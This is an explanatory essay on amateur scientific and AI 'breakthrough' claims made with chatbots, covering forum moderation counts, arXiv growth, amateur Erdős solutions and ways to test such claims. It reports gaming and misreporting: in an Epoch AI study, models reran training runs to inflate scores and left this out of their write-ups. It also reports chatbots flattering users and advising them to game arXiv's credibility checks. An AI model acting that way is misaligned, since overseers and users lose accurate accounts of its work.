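Most people who leave a chatbot conversation convinced they have made a discovery probably never tell anyone. In July 2025 a LessWrong commenter guessed that for each person who posts, about a hundred others have had similar conversations and not posted, with a range of ten to ten thousand. The people who do publish often give their reasons.

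### What the authors want

Many authors ask for criticism. LessWrong's *Moderation Log*, a public list of what the site's moderators reject, displayed ten rejected posts at one point in mid-2025. One proposes a "responsibility-based" economy and asks for constructive critique in its title. Another is by someone who had an idea while doing chores and writes, "I honestly want to be less wrong". A newcomer whose comment the moderators rejected was thrilled to find a place where people cared about questions the newcomer had been thinking about for years. These writers want an informed reader, and some of them may previously have had only the chatbot.

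The wish to be first can delay publication as well as prompt it. One person, who found that their project closely matched the warning signs in *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, recalled a year later that they had refused to put the ideas anywhere public "in case they were good". They wrote to experts privately, heard nothing, and eventually decided to prepare a paper for peer review, because reviewers would have to honestly try to judge it. The builders of the lawful-recursive prototype applied for a patent before announcing it.

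There is less evidence that authors want money. A patent application suggests commercial hopes, but the idea in the "proto-AGI" draft was given away.

Other authors feel obliged to warn people, as Brooks did about encryption. A rejected comment on LessWrong says that anyone who meets AI "at its true core" has an eternal responsibility to keep it from manipulation and misuse. Someone who believes this may think it irresponsible to keep quiet until an expert has checked the claim.

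### Chatbots that recommend a venue

In July 2025 Raemon, a LessWrong moderator, suspected that chatbots were sending people to the site. A reader called Stephen spent 20 minutes checking. He tried xAI's Grok twice, ChatGPT once and a free chatbot on deepai.org once, without using his own accounts, then tried Claude and GPT-4o while logged in. The chatbots suggested LessWrong in all six conversations, usually among several places. ChatGPT's list also included the Alignment Forum, a sister site for specialist research.

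Six out of six supports only the claim that chatbots in mid-2025 named LessWrong about half the time or more when someone asked where to post such work. If a chatbot names the site with probability *p* and the conversations are independent, the chance of six hits in a row is *p*⁶, which stays above 5 percent until *p* drops below about 0.61. Stephen had also mentioned LessWrong before in the accounts he was logged in to, so those two chatbots may have picked the name up from him. Without them, the chance of four hits in a row is above 5 percent for any *p* above about 0.47. The test doesn't measure how many authors followed the advice.

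The result does affect how to read LessWrong's numbers. If chatbots direct people to LessWrong, the site gets more than its share of these posts, and scaling up from its size gives too high a total. Another commenter had scaled up in this way, reasoning that if one fairly small site received so many, the internet as a whole must be receiving an enormous number.

In 1991 Paul Ginsparg, a physicist at Cornell University, founded arXiv, a server where researchers share preprints, which are papers that have not yet been peer reviewed. Singh (2025) reports that Ginsparg was hiking with his son, who wondered how people outside research even knew about arXiv. The son asked a chatbot on his phone, "How do I publicize my new theory of the universe?" He never had to supply a theory. In less than five minutes, the chatbot wrote an abstract and a full paper with figures and references, and explained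 how to submit it to arXiv. When the son asked whether his lack of expertise would be a problem, the chatbot advised him to register with an institutional email address, because arXiv treated affiliation as a sign of credibility.

Singh expects such advice to change as arXiv publicises its rules, since language models largely repeat the public guidance in their training data. If it does change, chatbots may start sending newcomers to places that offer more feedback.

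### Hosts and AI companies

A finished document is easy to put online. The OpenAI forum and the community pages of Hugging Face publish users' posts without expert review. Zenodo, a repository run by the physics laboratory CERN, accepts almost any research document and gives it a publication date and a version number. In April 2026, an independent researcher used it to publish an *Open Letter* (2026) about arXiv, which had refused to exempt them from its rule that first-time submitters need an endorsement from an established author. The letter doesn't announce a discovery, but people can also use Zenodo to publish theories that have been rejected elsewhere.

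It is less clear that forums reward bold claims. A daily reader of the Effective Altruism Forum, a site about how to do the most good where AI safety is a frequent subject, complained in *Wholly AI generated posts should not be allowed* about a stream of long posts by brand-new users, each with a single upvote. On LessWrong, one regular had seen posts plainly written by a chatbot reach a score of about 20, which is modest there but would encourage a newcomer. Universities reward publication much more reliably, because they use paper counts as a measure of performance, but that incentive applies mostly to professionals.

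AI companies benefit when the public hears that chatbots make discoveries, and OpenAI's president has promoted a physics paper that grew out of work with GPT-5. OpenAI has also released Prism, a tool for writing research papers. *Flooded Zones Part 1* (2026), a blog post on the strain that AI puts on scholarly publishing, reports that Raphael Wimmer, who studies human–computer interaction at the University of Regensburg, used Prism to write up an experiment he had never performed. It took him 54 seconds. Stories about discoveries could plausibly make a chatbot's praise more believable to someone at home, but none of the authors discussed here says that company publicity influenced them.

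### From the chat to the inbox and back

No study has followed a representative group of authors, so the usual route can only be inferred from individual cases. It can begin with something trivial. According to one rejected LessWrong post, its subject began four weeks earlier with a request for "an image of a toasted sandwich", which later turned into "why".

The conversation then results in a document, and often a code repository or a website, as with *The Black Paper*. The author posts it on a forum, and may post it again elsewhere with a different description, as klietus did on Hacker News. Two of LessWrong's rejected comments, with slightly different titles, promote what looks like the same "reflective" architecture for AI.

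Many authors also write to experts, who seldom reply, as Brooks found. The author who kept their ideas private later decided that the experts were probably "swamped by loads of nonsense that looks like mine". If so, the author could not judge the theory by the lack of replies, because the experts may never have read it.

Authors often learn little more from being rejected by a forum. Of the ten posts, LessWrong rejected seven for relying too heavily on a language model, one because it was "not obviously not" written by one, and two because they were difficult to evaluate. None of these reasons identifies a mistake in the idea, so an author can accept the rejection and still believe in the discovery. The author can also ask the chatbot about the rejection, and it may explain it away, as ChatGPT did when experts didn't reply to Brooks.

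General warnings may not break the cycle either. The author with the private project felt "crushed and humiliated" after reading eggsyntax's list, but then half concluded that it applied to other people, because the AI had only helped organise the author's own reasoning. They carried on with the work, but now felt constant dread.

### How many claims do forums receive?

Several counts come from LessWrong, and they seem to disagree because they measure different things.

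| Count | What it covers | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 a day | Raemon's estimate of new users who report discovering an "emergent, recursive process" with a chatbot | July 2025 |
| About 8 a day, earlier under 1 | Average in a table by RobertM, a colleague of Raemon's | June 2025 |
| About 80 a month | Comments, which that table leaves out | June 2025 |
| About 30 a day, often nearer 60 | All new users waiting for a moderator | July 2025 |
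| At least 12 in 12 hours | Posts that the LessWrong team considered obviously written by AI | Early 2026 |

Raemon gave the first figure from memory and accepted that the table implied a lower one. Adding the 80 comments, a little under three a day, to the eight daily posts gives about eleven a day, at the bottom of his range. His impression of the queue implies a higher number. He thought the team rejected more than half of the 30 daily newcomers, and probably more than three quarters, as chatbot-written "slop", which would be 15 to 23 people or more. But he admitted that he might be mixing up different groups of users, and that moderators tend to put the job off, so a morning's queue can contain several days of arrivals. About ten a day is a fair estimate for mid-2025. Eight months later Raemon remembered his original figure as 15 to 20, which is a reason not to rely on its exact value.

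Even ten a day is too high for breakthrough claims alone, because the site also rejects other texts that depend on a chatbot. Five of the ten rejected posts in the log concern AI systems or computation, including a "symbolic intelligence system" built on GPT and a model of cognition with three dimensions of time. Another offers a theory of consciousness meant to resolve the paradoxes of quantum physics. The rest include an essay on the future of civilisation and a plan for a new economy. Ten posts are too few to give a reliable proportion, but they show that counting AI-written texts is different from counting claimed breakthroughs.

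Counts can also be far too low. Software made the great majority of LessWrong's rejections for AI writing, but a user who searched the moderation page in early 2026 counted only those that moderators had made by hand. The user found about a dozen in six months, while the site had accepted 507 posts in February alone, and concluded that such rejections came to less than 1 percent of posts.

The increase in 2025 also appeared outside LessWrong. 404 Media's *Pro-AI Subreddit Bans 'Uptick' of Users Who Suffer from AI Delusions* covers an announcement by the moderators of r/accelerate, a pro-AI Reddit community, that they had quietly banned "over 100" people who believed they had made an incredible discovery, or had created or become a god. The moderators had noticed more of them that month. The figure is a running total with no start date and includes religious claims, so it can't be converted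 into a daily rate of claimed discoveries. It is still useful as an independent report from AI supporters that such posts were becoming more common.

The figure of 15 to 20 posts a day in the complaint about the Effective Altruism Forum covers everything on the page for the day, including posts that people wrote themselves. One title from the day of the complaint begins "From AI Tool to Being?" and goes on to memory, time and reflection. These numbers can't be added into a total because one author may post the same theory on several sites.

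### Amateurs and professionals on preprint servers

Much larger numbers come from arXiv. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), which announced a limit on submissions per author, gives the server's figures for three Septembers. Singh gives the figure for 2025, and Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) gives the figure for October 2026, the first month under the limit.

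| Month | Submissions to arXiv |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| September 2025 | about 26,000 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 |
| October 2026 | 42,152 |

Growth sped up from about 26 percent in the year to September 2025 to about 55 percent in the following year. The October record partly reflects the month's extra day, as the daily average rose by only about 1 percent.

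Ginsparg's data also show that the rejection rate, low and stable for years, climbed sharply from 2023, when ChatGPT came into wide use. In July 2026 arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that the number of papers held back for closer review had grown even faster than the rejection rate. engrXiv, a smaller server for engineering, received a flood of papers that sounded plausibly technical but made little sense, and its moderators declined roughly half of all submissions, according to its *wrap of 2025* (2025).

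It is harder to tell how much of this comes from amateurs. In October 2025 Ginsparg attributed the surge mainly to new submitters rather than long-time contributors "going to the dark side". Some of the newcomers were acting in good faith after a chatbot had encouraged them for too long, and his example sounds like Brooks. Others were padding their CVs with empty survey articles or citing one another to look influential. New submitters aren't necessarily amateurs, though, since some may be doctoral students submitting a first paper.

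A year later arXiv described a different problem. Boboris reports a sharp increase in submissions *per author*. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a relatively small proportion of authors were submitting many low-quality papers (quoted in Gault, 2026). The endorsement rule took effect in January 2026 and should have kept out many people without contacts in research, yet submissions kept rising faster than before. Most of the growth in 2026 therefore probably came from people who already had some connection to academic publishing.

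The kinds of paper that arXiv complains about also suggest that professional researchers are writing them. Gault lists thin papers of narrow scope and "salami" papers, in which researchers cut one study into several articles. 404 Media reported in 2025 that arXiv was getting hundreds of computer science review articles a month, which language models make easy to produce. arXiv's artificial intelligence section has grown most, more than sixfold in two years according to The Insider (2026), a Russian-language news site, though Gault applies the sixfold increase to computer science as a whole. Some of this growth will be sound work that researchers now finish faster, and prolific authors told Times Higher Education that there is an explanation for their output.

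Journals and conferences, where amateurs are rare, have seen a similar change. *Flooded Zones Part 1* describes a study in which Claudine Gartenberg and colleagues examined submissions to the management journal *Organization Science*. Submissions rose by 42 percent after ChatGPT appeared. Manuscripts with little or no AI-written text declined, so the entire increase came from those with more of it. At ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, the makers of an AI-text detector estimated that 9 percent of about 19,000 submitted papers were more than half AI-written. Such detectors make mistakes, and neither figure measures the quality of the research.

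If 20 people a day, the top of Raemon's range, each sent a paper to arXiv as well, they would add about 600 papers a month. That is roughly 3 percent of the increase in arXiv's monthly total between September 2024 and September 2026, which was nearly 20,000. Not every amateur submits to LessWrong, so the true share could be several times larger. Still, arXiv's growth comes mostly from professional publishing, which makes it a poor measure of how many people believe they have made a breakthrough with a chatbot.

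Some amateurs do reach the server by unusual means. Sigurðsson mentions submitters who had no link to a scientific collaboration but listed it as an author of their paper without telling its members.

### How the mix changed in 2026

Around March 2026, eight months after his first estimate, Raemon wrote that LessWrong was receiving far fewer posts about awakened chatbots and recursion. The posts replacing them looked more like research. Typically, the author has spent months working on machine-learning experiments with ChatGPT. Some experiments are *ablations*, which remove one part of a system to see whether it causes a result. Others alter the *residual stream*, the running set of numbers that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to. The author often says they have a degree in another subject and have made a reasonable effort to check the work.

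Raemon found these posts plausible at a glance, but most did not explain why the experiment should be interesting or how it related to earlier discussion. They also took more effort to judge, and the moderators disagreed about whether a couple of them were legitimate work, which rarely happens with texts about spirals and resonance.

Better models may be part of the reason. Newer chatbots tend to endorse delusions less often, and current ones can write and run a real experiment for someone who doesn't program. No one has tested this explanation, and LessWrong's filters may also have discouraged the older type of post. If better models are responsible, some people would have moved from "awakening" posts to claims that take longer to check, and a drop in "awakening" posts would not mean that fewer people mistakenly believe they have found something.

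Another group appeared later in 2026. Twice in one week, new users told the moderators that Claude had said it was really important for it to talk to its creators, and asked for help posting about this on LessWrong. They usually brought a philosophical treatise that they said Claude had written. Raemon connected these requests with Claude Opus 4.7, the version some of the users named. Two cases are too few to show a trend, but the motive was new to him. These users seemed worried and wanted to do the right thing, whereas the previous year's users had seemed excited that something out of science fiction was happening to them.

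Raemon was fairly confident that this was role-play between user and model, but he didn't think it absurd that some future model might really try to reach its makers. A model that talks about its existence during a long conversation about AI and existence is continuing the subject, so its request to reach them is weak evidence of a goal. He would take it much more seriously if a model that was building a web application interrupted the work, unprompted, with a message for its creator.

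## How often are outsiders' AI-assisted results real?

The use of AI is no longer a good reason to dismiss a claimed discovery. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) calls this the first historically significant proof from an AI model. Tim Gowers, one of nine mathematicians who commented on the proof in a companion paper, wrote that he would have recommended a human-written version to a leading journal without hesitation.

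A casual announcement isn't a good reason to dismiss a result either. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* covers the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when one set of polynomial formulas can be undone by another. The mathematician Alpöge announced on X, in lower case, that the conjecture was false, and thanked "fable" (Anthropic's model) for working during the World Cup final. Several independent mathematicians have since verified the disproof.

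Both of these results came from professionals. The best evidence about outsiders comes from the other problems that Erdős left behind.

### Amateurs and the Erdős problems

Erdős posed thousands of problems in papers and letters. In early 2023 Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, started collecting them on a website. Where the wording was ambiguous, he worked out the most sensible version. He added a comment section in August 2025, and it attracted people without academic jobs. Wouter van Doorn, one of the most active, works for a customer service company and had almost finished a master's degree in mathematics ten years earlier. In November 2025 he posted a partial solution he had found without AI. Terence Tao thought he saw a flaw in it, but van Doorn convinced him it was correct.

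Liam Price and Kevin Barreto, two friends in their early twenties, began giving batches of the problems to ChatGPT in December 2025. Price had studied some mathematics at college but left before finishing, and Barreto was an undergraduate at Cambridge. They noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it nobody knew the answer, so they began making problems sound easier than they were.

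Early on Christmas morning, Barreto posted a proof for Problem 333, which is about sums of sets of whole numbers. He wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, this was the first time a language model had solved an Erdős problem by itself before any human had. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the mistake, said he had now fallen for this twice, and asked the site's members to search the literature more carefully.

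By 4 January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro had given the two a solution to Problem 728, which is about when certain numbers are divisible by others. This time nobody could find an earlier proof. Barreto checked the logic with Aristotle, a tool from the start-up Harmonic. It translates proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. The result was real, but *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) lists 728 among the minor open problems that were solved with known methods.

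Their work on Problem 1196 was more important. It concerns *primitive* sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another, such as {2, 5, 9, 21}. Erdős gave every primitive set *A* a score:

f(A) = Σ 1/(a · log a), summed over all numbers a in A

With natural logarithms, the example scores about 0.91. In 2022, Jared Duker Lichtman, now at Stanford University, proved that the set of all prime numbers has the highest possible score, about 1.64. Erdős also guessed that for sets containing only large numbers, the highest possible score drops towards 1 as the numbers grow. Lichtman had tried to prove this too, but got stuck.

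Price knew none of this history when he gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro on an idle Monday afternoon in April 2026, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*. His prompt, which a reader posted in pr337h4m's Hacker News thread *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*, told the model not to search the internet and presented the problem as a test of whether it could write new and creative proofs. The model worked for 80 minutes and produced what looked to Price like a solution. He sent it to Barreto, who alerted experts.

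Tao said that everyone who had worked on the problem began with the same standard moves, while the model used a formula well known in related areas that nobody had thought to apply here. The model's text was poor, and Lichtman said an expert had to sift through it to understand it. He and Tao then shortened the proof, and in May they published a paper on the problem with Price, Barreto and others.

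Price says he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the chatbot's solutions. He asks a fresh copy of the chatbot to check each attempt until one looks workable, then relies on Barreto to find mathematicians willing to read it. Price only had to choose the problem, write the prompt and notice a promising answer to get a real result, because other people checked the answer.

### How many attempts fail or repeat known work?

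Others besides Price and Barreto have rediscovered old results. One of the problems that GPT-5.2 Pro solved in January, number 397, turned out to be a question from the 2012 test that selects China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Scientific American reported that AI tools had helped change the status of about 100 Erdős problems to "solved" since October 2025, but mostly by searching the literature. Those searches are useful, but they find forgotten proofs rather than new ones.

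Researchers have also run AI systems through long lists of the problems, which allows them to count failures. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind reported that its system had found new or existing solutions to 13 of 700 problems listed as open on Bloom's site. Quanta Magazine counts four of the solutions as new and nine as old, while *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, counts five and eight. By either count, the system produced seemingly new solutions to less than 1 percent of the problems. The survey warns against treating 13 in 700 as a success rate, because that figure mixes proofs with literature searches and some of the listed problems were not actually open.

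In May, another DeepMind team solved 9 of 353 open problems, or 2.5 percent, for a few hundred dollars per problem. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AI systems on 68 open problems that Bloom had chosen for their interest and difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, or 3 percent, with a budget of $300 per problem. The score is low, but until recently any score above zero would have astonished mathematicians.

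These rates are for specialists who tried every problem on a list and checked the answers. There seems to be no similar count for amateurs, and one would be hard to make because most people don't announce failed attempts. Lists of announced solutions leave those failures out. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), which surveys AI-assisted papers on open problems, presents its results as evidence about the kinds of claims people make, not as a count of problems that AI has solved.

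Bloom was surprised that, before OpenAI's announcement in May, hobbyists and undergraduates using public chatbots had produced most of the new results, ahead of companies with stronger internal models. But he also says that people who can't verify a chatbot's output are posting more and more papers of 100 to 200 pages in which AI wrote the proof, checked it and wrote the paper. He says no human has read these papers or will, so nobody would know if some of them contained a correct proof.

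### The composer's physics paper

Brandon Yates writes music for the animated series *Death Battle* and has no formal training in physics. Retraction Watch's *A composer published a paper on theoretical physics* describes how his physics hobby led to a dispute. In January 2026, after watching lectures by the physicist Eric Poisson, Yates built a computer algebra program to explore *junction conditions*, the rules in general relativity for joining two spacetimes along a thin shell. By March he had a result he thought might be new. He spent several weeks trying to understand it and searching the literature, then submitted a paper to the *International Journal of Geometric Methods in Modern Physics*. He says the reviewers asked only for changes in presentation. The paper appeared on 20 June.

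The next day a physicist, who would not give Retraction Watch his full name, wrote to the journal. He argued that someone with no scientific education was unlikely to have written such a technical paper without "an aggressive, AI-assisted workflow". Retraction Watch doesn't report that he found any error in the paper. Yates said he had used AI for academic phrasing, typesetting and help with a Python script that verifies the result, and that the mathematics did not depend on AI output.

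Francesco Bajardi, co-executive editor of the journal, called Yates's lack of affiliation and background "clearly suspicious". But the journal had found no evidence of improper AI use and was no longer investigating, although it couldn't rule it out. Poisson, who also read the paper, saw no sign of major AI involvement and nothing objectionable. He described the work as a straightforward exercise "with no particular interest nor novelty".

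The complaint was about who or what wrote the paper, while Poisson's verdict was mostly about the physics. A commenter on the article suggested that Yates give a talk and take questions from experts. That would show how well he understands the subject, but not whether the equations are right. Price, for example, can't explain a result that is correct.

Yates's paper is a confirmed but modest success. It passed peer review, and a leading specialist found nothing wrong with it but also nothing new. Yates had not claimed a breakthrough, only a result that might be novel, which is probably one reason the paper held up.

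Peer review is also a weaker test than outsiders tend to assume. In 2014, the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had two committees judge the same papers, and they repeated the experiment in 2021. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a different committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Journals in mathematical physics work differently, so these figures don't apply directly to them, but acceptance by two or three reviewers can't establish that a result is important.

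### What the confirmed results have in common

Other people had posed the problems that Price and Barreto solved. Price didn't need to persuade anyone that 1196 was worth solving, because Lichtman had already spent time on it. Bloom's site gave the exact statement to prove, and it was clear what would count as success because a proof either establishes the statement or doesn't. Lean checked the answer to 728, and Tao and Lichtman checked the answer to 1196, so neither check depended on the authors or the chatbot.

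Yates chose his own question, so his case fits less well. But he worked with established equations, and anyone with the right software can repeat the algebra. Professionals rely on outside checks too. According to Harvard University's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?*, the physicists who got a new formula for gluons (the particles that carry the strong nuclear force) from GPT-5.2 spent a week breaking down the solution and checking it by hand.

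Each check covers only part of a claim. Lean can verify that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to confirm that the statement matches the original question. Lean also can't reveal that an answer has already been published, such as one Erdős published in 1977. For Problem 728, Barreto needed Lean to check the logic and a community of people who knew the literature to check that the result was new.

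Most chat-generated breakthrough claims have none of these advantages. *The Black Paper*, for instance, addresses a problem of its author's own choosing in terms its author invented, and it reports no measurement that a stranger could repeat. Price had less expertise than the task required, but he could borrow the rest because mathematicians already agreed on what an answer would look like.

### Can a chatbot invent a new AI method?

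A new AI method is harder to confirm than a proof because someone has to train models with and without it and compare them. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, tested whether leading models could do this whole process themselves. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises the results. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of time on graphics processors (GPUs) and no internet access, and each was asked to invent a post-training method that beat a strong existing baseline. The standard for comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

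Sol achieved 15 percent of SDPO's gain over the baseline in a comparison that used similar training times and counted only improvements that the task allowed. A more generous reading gives 35 percent, but Sol's method made training much slower. Sol's small gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods that it had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models overstated what they had achieved. When they got stuck, they repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance. If a method does nothing and its scores vary randomly along a bell curve, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the true value. The transcripts show that both models recognised that repeating runs would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model), but mentioned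 them only in passing in its write-up. Sol's write-up left them out. Both described their methods in detail but barely acknowledged the existing work behind them.

An amateur who asks a chatbot to run experiments may receive a similar write-up. Even if nearly every statement in it is true, it can give a false impression because the reader doesn't see the discarded runs. Owen and Bye had the transcripts and knew what to look for.

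By the time Epoch AI published, there were newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several bad results. Neither model fully solved the task, so implementing a known idea was difficult, as well as thinking of a new one.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents more freedom. They took research questions from two unpublished papers, one about the personas of language models and one about detecting changes in the data given to a model that works with tables. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, computing time for experiments and full internet access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as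 they would conference submissions. One got a 2 out of 6 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all of the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and their early hypotheses resembled the human researchers' own. But they dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small, weak tests, and presented the failures as findings. One reviewer objected that the agent had concluded that no signal could work after a few had failed. AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same weaknesses before the humans did, but the agents added caveats rather than changing their approach. They finished with more than half of their budget for model use left.

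Unlike Epoch AI, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant misreporting. Their agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. The tasks may explain part of the difference, since Epoch AI's models had a score to beat and therefore a number to inflate. Both studies provide limited evidence. Epoch AI compared the models with only one human method. Kirgis and colleagues used only two papers, and their graders had their own approach to the question and knew that AI had written the submissions. However, a repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways.

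Agents do better when someone else sets the goal and a program scores the results. The company Prime Intellect had agents try to reduce the number of steps needed to train a small language model. They started from 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Fable 5 and Opus 5 did much better than the other models, but every successful technique resembled something in the literature, and no run produced a fundamentally new method.

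But a conversation with a chatbot can contribute to a real AI method. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in November that agents were completing 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), the company's pre-training researchers credited people with every central idea for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. One of the researchers had the main idea, but it started to work well only after Codex suggested a change.

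These researchers could tell that the change worked because they could train a model with it. Someone at home who has the same conversation usually can't do that, so even if the suggestion is equally good, nobody can distinguish it from the many that fail.

### What one passed test means when real breakthroughs are rare

Suppose that 1 in 2,000 chat-generated breakthrough claims is real, and that a test passes 90 percent of real claims and 5 percent of false ones. These numbers are assumptions, since no one has measured the true ones. LessWrong received about ten chatbot-dependent texts a day in mid-2025, or around 3,650 a year. Even if every one had claimed a breakthrough, only about two a year would be real at the assumed rate.

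Out of 20,000 claims, ten would then be real, and the test would pass nine of those. It would also pass 5 percent of the 19,990 false claims, which is about 1,000. In total, about 1,009 claims would pass and nine of them would be real, so a claim that passes has about a 0.9 percent chance of being real. The test is fairly good, but there are so many false claims that the 5 percent it passes far outnumber the real ones.

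A few more tests help a lot if they are independent, meaning that a false claim that passes one is no more likely than other false claims to pass the next. Each pass then multiplies the odds that the claim is real by 0.90 ÷ 0.05 = 18. Odds that start at 1 to 1,999 rise to 324 to 1,999 after two passes and 5,832 to 1,999 after three. The table converts these odds to probabilities and repeats the calculation for a base rate of 1 in 100.

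| Independent tests passed | If 1 claim in 2,000 is real | If 1 claim in 100 is real |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05% | 1% |
| One | 0.9% | 15% |
| Two | 14% | 77% |
| Three | 74% | 98% |

The share of claims that are real depends on the kind of claim. For an announced solution to a listed Erdős problem, 1 in 100 or better seems reasonable, given how often the research teams' systems succeed, although their figures count problems tried rather than solutions announced. For a new AI architecture whose author has run no experiment, even 1 in 2,000 may be too high. Better models should raise both rates, but they also make false claims easier to produce, which would lower them.

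A strict test can do more than several lenient ones. If a test passes 90 percent of real claims but only 1 false claim in 10,000, passing it once raises the probability that a claim is real from 0.05 percent to about 82 percent. A proof in Lean can be this strict about logic, provided the formal statement is the right one. This is why Barreto could convince strangers of 728 so quickly, and why a long unverified proof convinces almost nobody.

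A language model can supply clear prose, professional-looking formulas, relevant references and working code whether or not the idea is sound. So when a model wrote the text, a false claim that passes a check on its prose will probably pass a check on its formulas too, and the second check adds little evidence.

A second test adds much less evidence when the same polish helps a claim pass both. Suppose that a claim has passed one test, and that 95 percent of the remaining real claims would pass a second, but so would 80 percent of the remaining false ones, because the same model polished everything. Passing the second test multiplies the odds by only 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.2. The probability that the claim is real rises from 0.9 percent to about 1.1 percent, compared with 14 percent if the tests had been independent. Ten polished features of a document may therefore be evidence of little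 more than the author's use of a good chatbot.

Tests are more independent when they would fail for different reasons. A literature search can show that a correct proof was already published fifty years ago, which a proof checker can't do. A stranger who repeats an experiment from scratch may find that the original result came from a lucky run, even if the write-up left that out.

### Does writing to the wrong expert count against a claim?

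4 gravitons' *Showing Me Your Amateur Breakthrough Is Evidence That It's Wrong* (2026) proposes judging a claim partly by whom it was sent to, which doesn't require reading it. The blogger, a former physicist who is now a science journalist, wrote for Anthropic's science blog about using AI on a serious physics problem, and readers responded by sending in their own discoveries. The blogger answered that scientists specialise so narrowly that only a few people can evaluate any particular idea. Those people write the papers on the subject, so anyone who reads the papers knows who they are. Someone who writes to the wrong person probably hasn't read the papers, and is more likely to believe something nonsensical.

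The argument holds if people with false claims write to the wrong expert more often than people with real ones, which is plausible. Suppose that 80 percent of people with false claims do this and 40 percent of those with real ones. A misdirected email then halves the odds that a claim is real, from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 4,000. This changes little, because the claim was almost certainly false already. The email is more informative when the starting odds are better, since it would lower a 1 in 3 chance of being real to 1 in 5.

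The known cases partly support the blogger's argument. Brooks wrote to security agencies and to specialists he found on LinkedIn about a worthless theory of numbers. Price hadn't read the literature on primitive sets, a bad sign by the blogger's reasoning, yet the proof was right. But it also reached the right readers, through Barreto and a website that experts in the field were following. A few cases can't show how often either outcome occurs.

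People also write to the wrong person for innocent reasons. Experts rarely reply to strangers, so an author may have tried everyone on the short list before turning to a journalist. An outsider may also be good at the mathematics but know nobody in the field. The blogger's advice is still sensible for both, because a journalist would have to find an independent specialist anyway before an editor would publish the story.

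Whom an author chooses to email is a clue to how well the author knows the field. It no longer matters once someone has checked the claim itself, for example if Lean accepts the proof and the formal statement correctly expresses the claim. Authors can also ask a chatbot who works on a subject and get a list of suitable names without reading any papers, so an email to the right person will probably become weaker evidence of the author's knowledge.

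## How can one tell an AI design from text that resembles one?

A design contains enough detail for a stranger to build the thing and find out whether it works. Text that only resembles a design may have the same headings, diagrams and formulas, but a programmer who tried to build it would have to invent the important parts. Six tests help to separate the two, and it makes sense to apply them in order of cost:

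1. Specification. Could a stranger write the program from the description? That takes the inputs, the outputs, what the system stores, which parts change with experience, the objective (the quantity that the system tries to raise or lower) and the update rule (how it changes those parts to do so).
2. Substitution. Replace each new term with a plain one and read the text again. What claim remains?
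3. Earlier work. What is the closest existing method, and what exactly is different?
4. Prediction. Which result would show that the idea is wrong?
5. A small run. Does the design beat a baseline, the existing method it has to improve on, with equal computing time and over several runs? Does the gain disappear when someone removes the new part?
6. Replication. Does somebody with no stake in the idea get the same result?

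Every step up to the prediction takes only reading, searching and thought. A small run can cost a few dollars. A replication takes another competent person's time, which is often harder to get than money. A design that fails on specification needs no further testing until its author fills the gaps, because nobody can run an experiment on a system if they have to guess its parts.

A commenter under *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* advises against asking a chatbot whether an idea is novel, because it will readily say yes, and suggests asking for prior art instead. Chatbots seldom report that a long search found nothing, so an empty result is some evidence that the idea is new. Even strange ideas tend to have predecessors. Another participant had written an essay in deliberate imitation of a crank, arguing that ageing extends lifespan. A third remembered hearing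 a similar idea at conferences on ageing, where people discuss ageing as a protection against cancer, and a quick search turned up an article on the subject.

### Testing "The Black Paper"

*The Black Paper*, the LessWrong post by klietus that promises AGI through "symbolic compression", is more specific than its vocabulary suggests. It describes a system that stores structured notes and passes the relevant ones to a language model.

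| What a programmer needs | What klietus provides |
|---|---|
| Input | A story or other text |
| Output | A reply from a language model, and new "symbols" |
| What the system stores | A catalogue of symbols, each with a name, three glyphs, a summary, subject areas and links to other symbols |
| What changes with experience | The catalogue, while the model's weights stay fixed |
| Objective | "Compression fidelity", with no way to calculate it |
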